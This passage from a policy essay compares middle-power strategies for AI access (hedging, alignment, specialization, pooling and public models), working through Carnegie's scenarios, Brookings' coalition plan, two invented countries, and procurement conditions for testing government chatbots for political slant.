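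Hedging means buying from several suppliers and building domestic systems only where independence is essential. A country that hedges needs engineers who can make American cloud services, Chinese hardware and domestic models work together, and suppliers that will keep selling to it while it buys from their rivals. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the money and skills and face no immediate threat to their existence.

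These labels fit individual purchases better than whole countries. Chatham House uses the UAE as its main example of alignment, while the New Lines Institute describes it as a hedger. Both descriptions are accurate, because the UAE had to align with the United States to get chips but could hedge by downloading models. After years of American pressure, the Emirati company G42 sold its Chinese holdings to secure its partnership with the United States, but the Emirati developers of K2 Think still built on a Chinese model.

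### Carnegie's two variables

Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the right strategy also depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Together, these two variables define four possible scenarios.

In "Chokepoint World", AI progresses quickly and a few American companies pull far ahead. They stop rivals from distilling their models, and Washington restricts the strongest systems for security reasons. Winter-Levy recommends that some middle powers find a position in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

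The other three worlds are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Their positions in the table and the advice for them are inferred from their names and the two variables.

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World: control something the supplier needs | Transform or Die: reorganise government and industry quickly |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access: negotiate for a place in a favoured group | Adopt for Advantage: compete on how well people use AI |

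Paying heavily for guaranteed access to the best models makes little sense when competitors can download models that are nearly as good. Countries then gain most by using AI well, and the speed of progress determines how long they have to learn to do so.

The gap between open and closed models is currently fairly small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Ability can be measured by the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. For closed models, that length has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If closed models improved twice as fast and open ones stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would rise to about 3.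 On Mozilla's figures, however, open models have recently been improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months.

RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the gap between great powers and middle powers may grow. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says the American lead gives Washington only a limited, and probably shrinking, opportunity to shape how AI spreads. Both could be right if China catches up with the United States while everyone else falls further behind. Middle powers would then have two strong suppliers to choose from but no comparable model of their own.

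Given this uncertainty, Winter-Levy favours supply-chain chokepoints because they are useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones. This is good advice for countries that already control one. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, so a country starting from nothing may wait a long time for leverage.

### Can middle powers pool their resources?

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would share work that needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres. Each country would keep control of its own applications and languages. The group would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who operates the technology and under whose law. It wouldn't try to beat China on price in robotics, since China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots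 installed worldwide in 2024.

Brookings says the plan would probably need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. It therefore proposes joint public purchasing. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, and binding promises to buy AI would give companies future revenue to borrow against, as early orders did for the European aircraft maker Airbus.

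Public purchasing would help, but less than the €2 trillion figure suggests, because companies must cover their running costs before they can repay investors. If, to use invented numbers, the project cost €300 billion and a fifth of its revenue was left after running costs, repaying the investment over ten years would take €150 billion in sales a year, even without interest. That is 7.5% of the €2 trillion EU public bodies spend each year on everything they buy, including roads and medicines. Japanese and Korean purchases would reduce the share, but private customers would still have to provide much of the revenue.

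A smaller start looks more realistic. Brookings suggests that a few governments and companies first fund one joint project based on Japan's Noetra and commit to buying its products. A defined product would also help them avoid the fate of Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that had little capital and no product that any single party was responsible for.

American retaliation is a more immediate risk than a shortage of money. Brookings lists possible measures, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. It recommends stockpiling chips, buying from more suppliers and making software easy to move. But the coalition would be most vulnerable at the start, before it had done any of this. A small industrial project that stayed on good terms with Pax Silica would give Washington less reason to object.

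A more ambitious plan would give it much more reason. Anton Leicht told interviewer Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. The group would compete directly with America's leading AI companies while still depending on American chips.

### The case for aligning with one power

The best argument for alignment is that countries can gain a great deal from AI without building it. Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The research organisation Forethought adds that most of the other things needed to turn AI into economic value are outside the United States, so other countries could receive much of the gain if they keep their access to AI. On this view, a country that pays for its own weaker model may fall behind neighbours that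 rent a better one.

Forethought suggests that a country could protect its access to AI by hosting secure data centres in return for a guarantee, buying shares in AI companies, or using so much AI that cutting it off would be expensive for the supplier.

These measures give companies a reason to keep selling, but Anthropic already had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers when the US government ordered the cut-off in June 2026. A useful guarantee would therefore have to come from the US government, and Chatham House recommends agreements between governments that set out when either side may suspend the arrangement. Military uses of AI will make such guarantees harder to get. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* argues that economic ties are sufficient while AI is mainly a civilian technology, but that countries need other leverage as governments come to treat it as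 a security matter.

Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejects the whole approach. She warns that Europe would offer American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for deeper dependence on them. Her objection is strong against a deal on those terms, but weaker if the host country charges a fair price for its electricity and gets computing capacity that it controls.

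### The case for publicly owned models

Chatham House's *The US–China AI race* (2025) proposes "Public AI" as a third way. Middle powers would build public models on shared infrastructure, and the systems would have to be open and work together. The commentary notes that countries such as India and Brazil built digital identity and payment systems for a fraction of what advanced economies spent on going digital. But public models would have to keep up with foreign rivals that improve every few months, which a payment system does not, and the commentary also says that Public AI may be a "moonshot".

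In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla. The data may be the most useful part for a government worried about foreign values, because outsiders can search it for state propaganda before anyone uses the model. Public ownership alone doesn't protect against propaganda, since a government could train its own model to present it favorably.

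| Strategy | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Specialize | The chosen product may lose its importance | Build on an existing strength, and fund one or two areas |
| Align | The supplier's government can still end access | Agree the terms of suspension, and keep a downloaded model |
| Pool | There is too little money, and Washington may retaliate | Begin with one funded product and committed buyers |
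| Hedge | It is complicated, and every supplier may become suspicious | Pay for independence only in critical services |
| Public model | It will trail the best closed models | Many public services don't need the best model |

The argument for public models is convincing for a pensions chatbot but not for national cyber-defence. The argument for pooling is the least certain, because it depends on several governments keeping their promises for years.

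### Two invented countries

Suppose one country makes a chemical coating that every advanced chip factory needs and nobody else can make. Another has cheap gas and hydropower but few manufacturers and engineers.

The chip-supply country should specialize. It should block any foreign takeover of the coating company and offer reliable supply in exchange for long-term access to the best models. It should rarely, if ever, threaten to stop exports. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends treating such leverage as a deterrent within alliances, and each threat would give customers another reason to look for a substitute. The country also needs an open-weight model ready to run, because an export ban would work too slowly to help if it suddenly lost access to a closed model. Its manufacturing base would make it a natural member of the Brookings coalition.

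A country whose main asset is energy has less leverage than it may think. Chatham House says that energy may give middle powers their highest potential leverage, and that it could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030. But many countries can sell electricity, and a company looking for a data-centre site can compare their offers. The company can't move a data centre once it is built, which gives the host country some power over it. However, the data centre's processors will eventually need replacing, and the new ones may require an American licence.

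This country should probably align with the United States, and settle the terms before construction of the data centre begins. It could ask for part of the centre's capacity to be reserved for its ministries and universities and run by a domestic operator. If the ministries lost access to a closed service, they could switch to an open-weight model on those machines. Training a national model from scratch would be a poor use of the country's few engineers, and adapting an open one to the local language would cost far less.

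The advice would change if the frontier premium were smaller. The chip-supply country would gain less from bargaining with its coating, because everyone could download a model almost as good as the ones it obtained. The energy country could rely more on free models and make fewer concessions to get closed ones, although it would still need someone to sell it chips.

### What the strategies say about model values

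The strategies mostly concern access to AI. Chatham House warns that aligned countries may have to adopt their supplier's standards, regulations and values even when these conflict with domestic preferences, but it doesn't discuss how to check a model's answers. Brookings includes culture, information and politics among the things at risk, but the purchases it proposes would depend on legal jurisdiction, security, reliability and control. A Japanese model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan could meet all four criteria.

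A country that supplies chips might use that leverage to secure permanent access to an American model and still have no say in which leaders the model will criticise. Hedging is more useful because officials can compare answers from different suppliers' models, but those models sometimes share a slant.

### Four conditions for a purchasing contract

The ministry with the pensions chatbot can deal with values more directly through its contract.

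A government should test the finished service in every language its citizens use, before signing and again after each update. The test needs more than a handful of questions. If a model slants 5% of its answers on a subject, a test of 20 questions has about a 36% chance of missing the slant completely, while a test of 60 has about a 5% chance. Someone outside the ministry buying the service should write the questions, because officials may not object to a slant in their own favour. China already requires multilingual testing, although partly to enforce its official positions.

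The contract should also require the supplier to name the base model and version, and any other model whose answers it used for training. Without this, the ministry wouldn't know which inherited positions to test for. American federal agencies already require similar information from their suppliers. Other governments could ask for the same documents, which should cost suppliers little extra to provide.

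Next, the ministry needs to be able to switch models. Chatham House recommends common technical standards for government purchases, reserved funds, and alternative suppliers with terms agreed in advance. The ministry should also run its backup model on real questions a few times a year and give it the same political tests as the main model. Otherwise an emergency switch could keep the service online but change what it tells citizens about a border dispute. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would have public bodies consider factors other than price when they buy these systems, but Brookings doubts the current draft would change many decisions.

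Finally, the ministry should publish the rules on what its chatbot won't discuss, and the chatbot should tell citizens when it withholds something. The ministry can publish its own hidden instructions and filter rules in full. It can't do this for behaviour the developer trained into the model, since even the developer may not know exactly why the model refuses a question. For that behaviour, it can publish the test results, so that citizens at least know which subjects the chatbot avoids.

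A small country may struggle to get a large supplier to accept these conditions. Harmonising purchasing standards, as Chatham House advises, would help, since a supplier is less likely to refuse ten governments than one. The governments could also share test questions and translate them into their own languages. That would cost very little and need no new chips, so they could begin well before agreeing on a joint computing centre.
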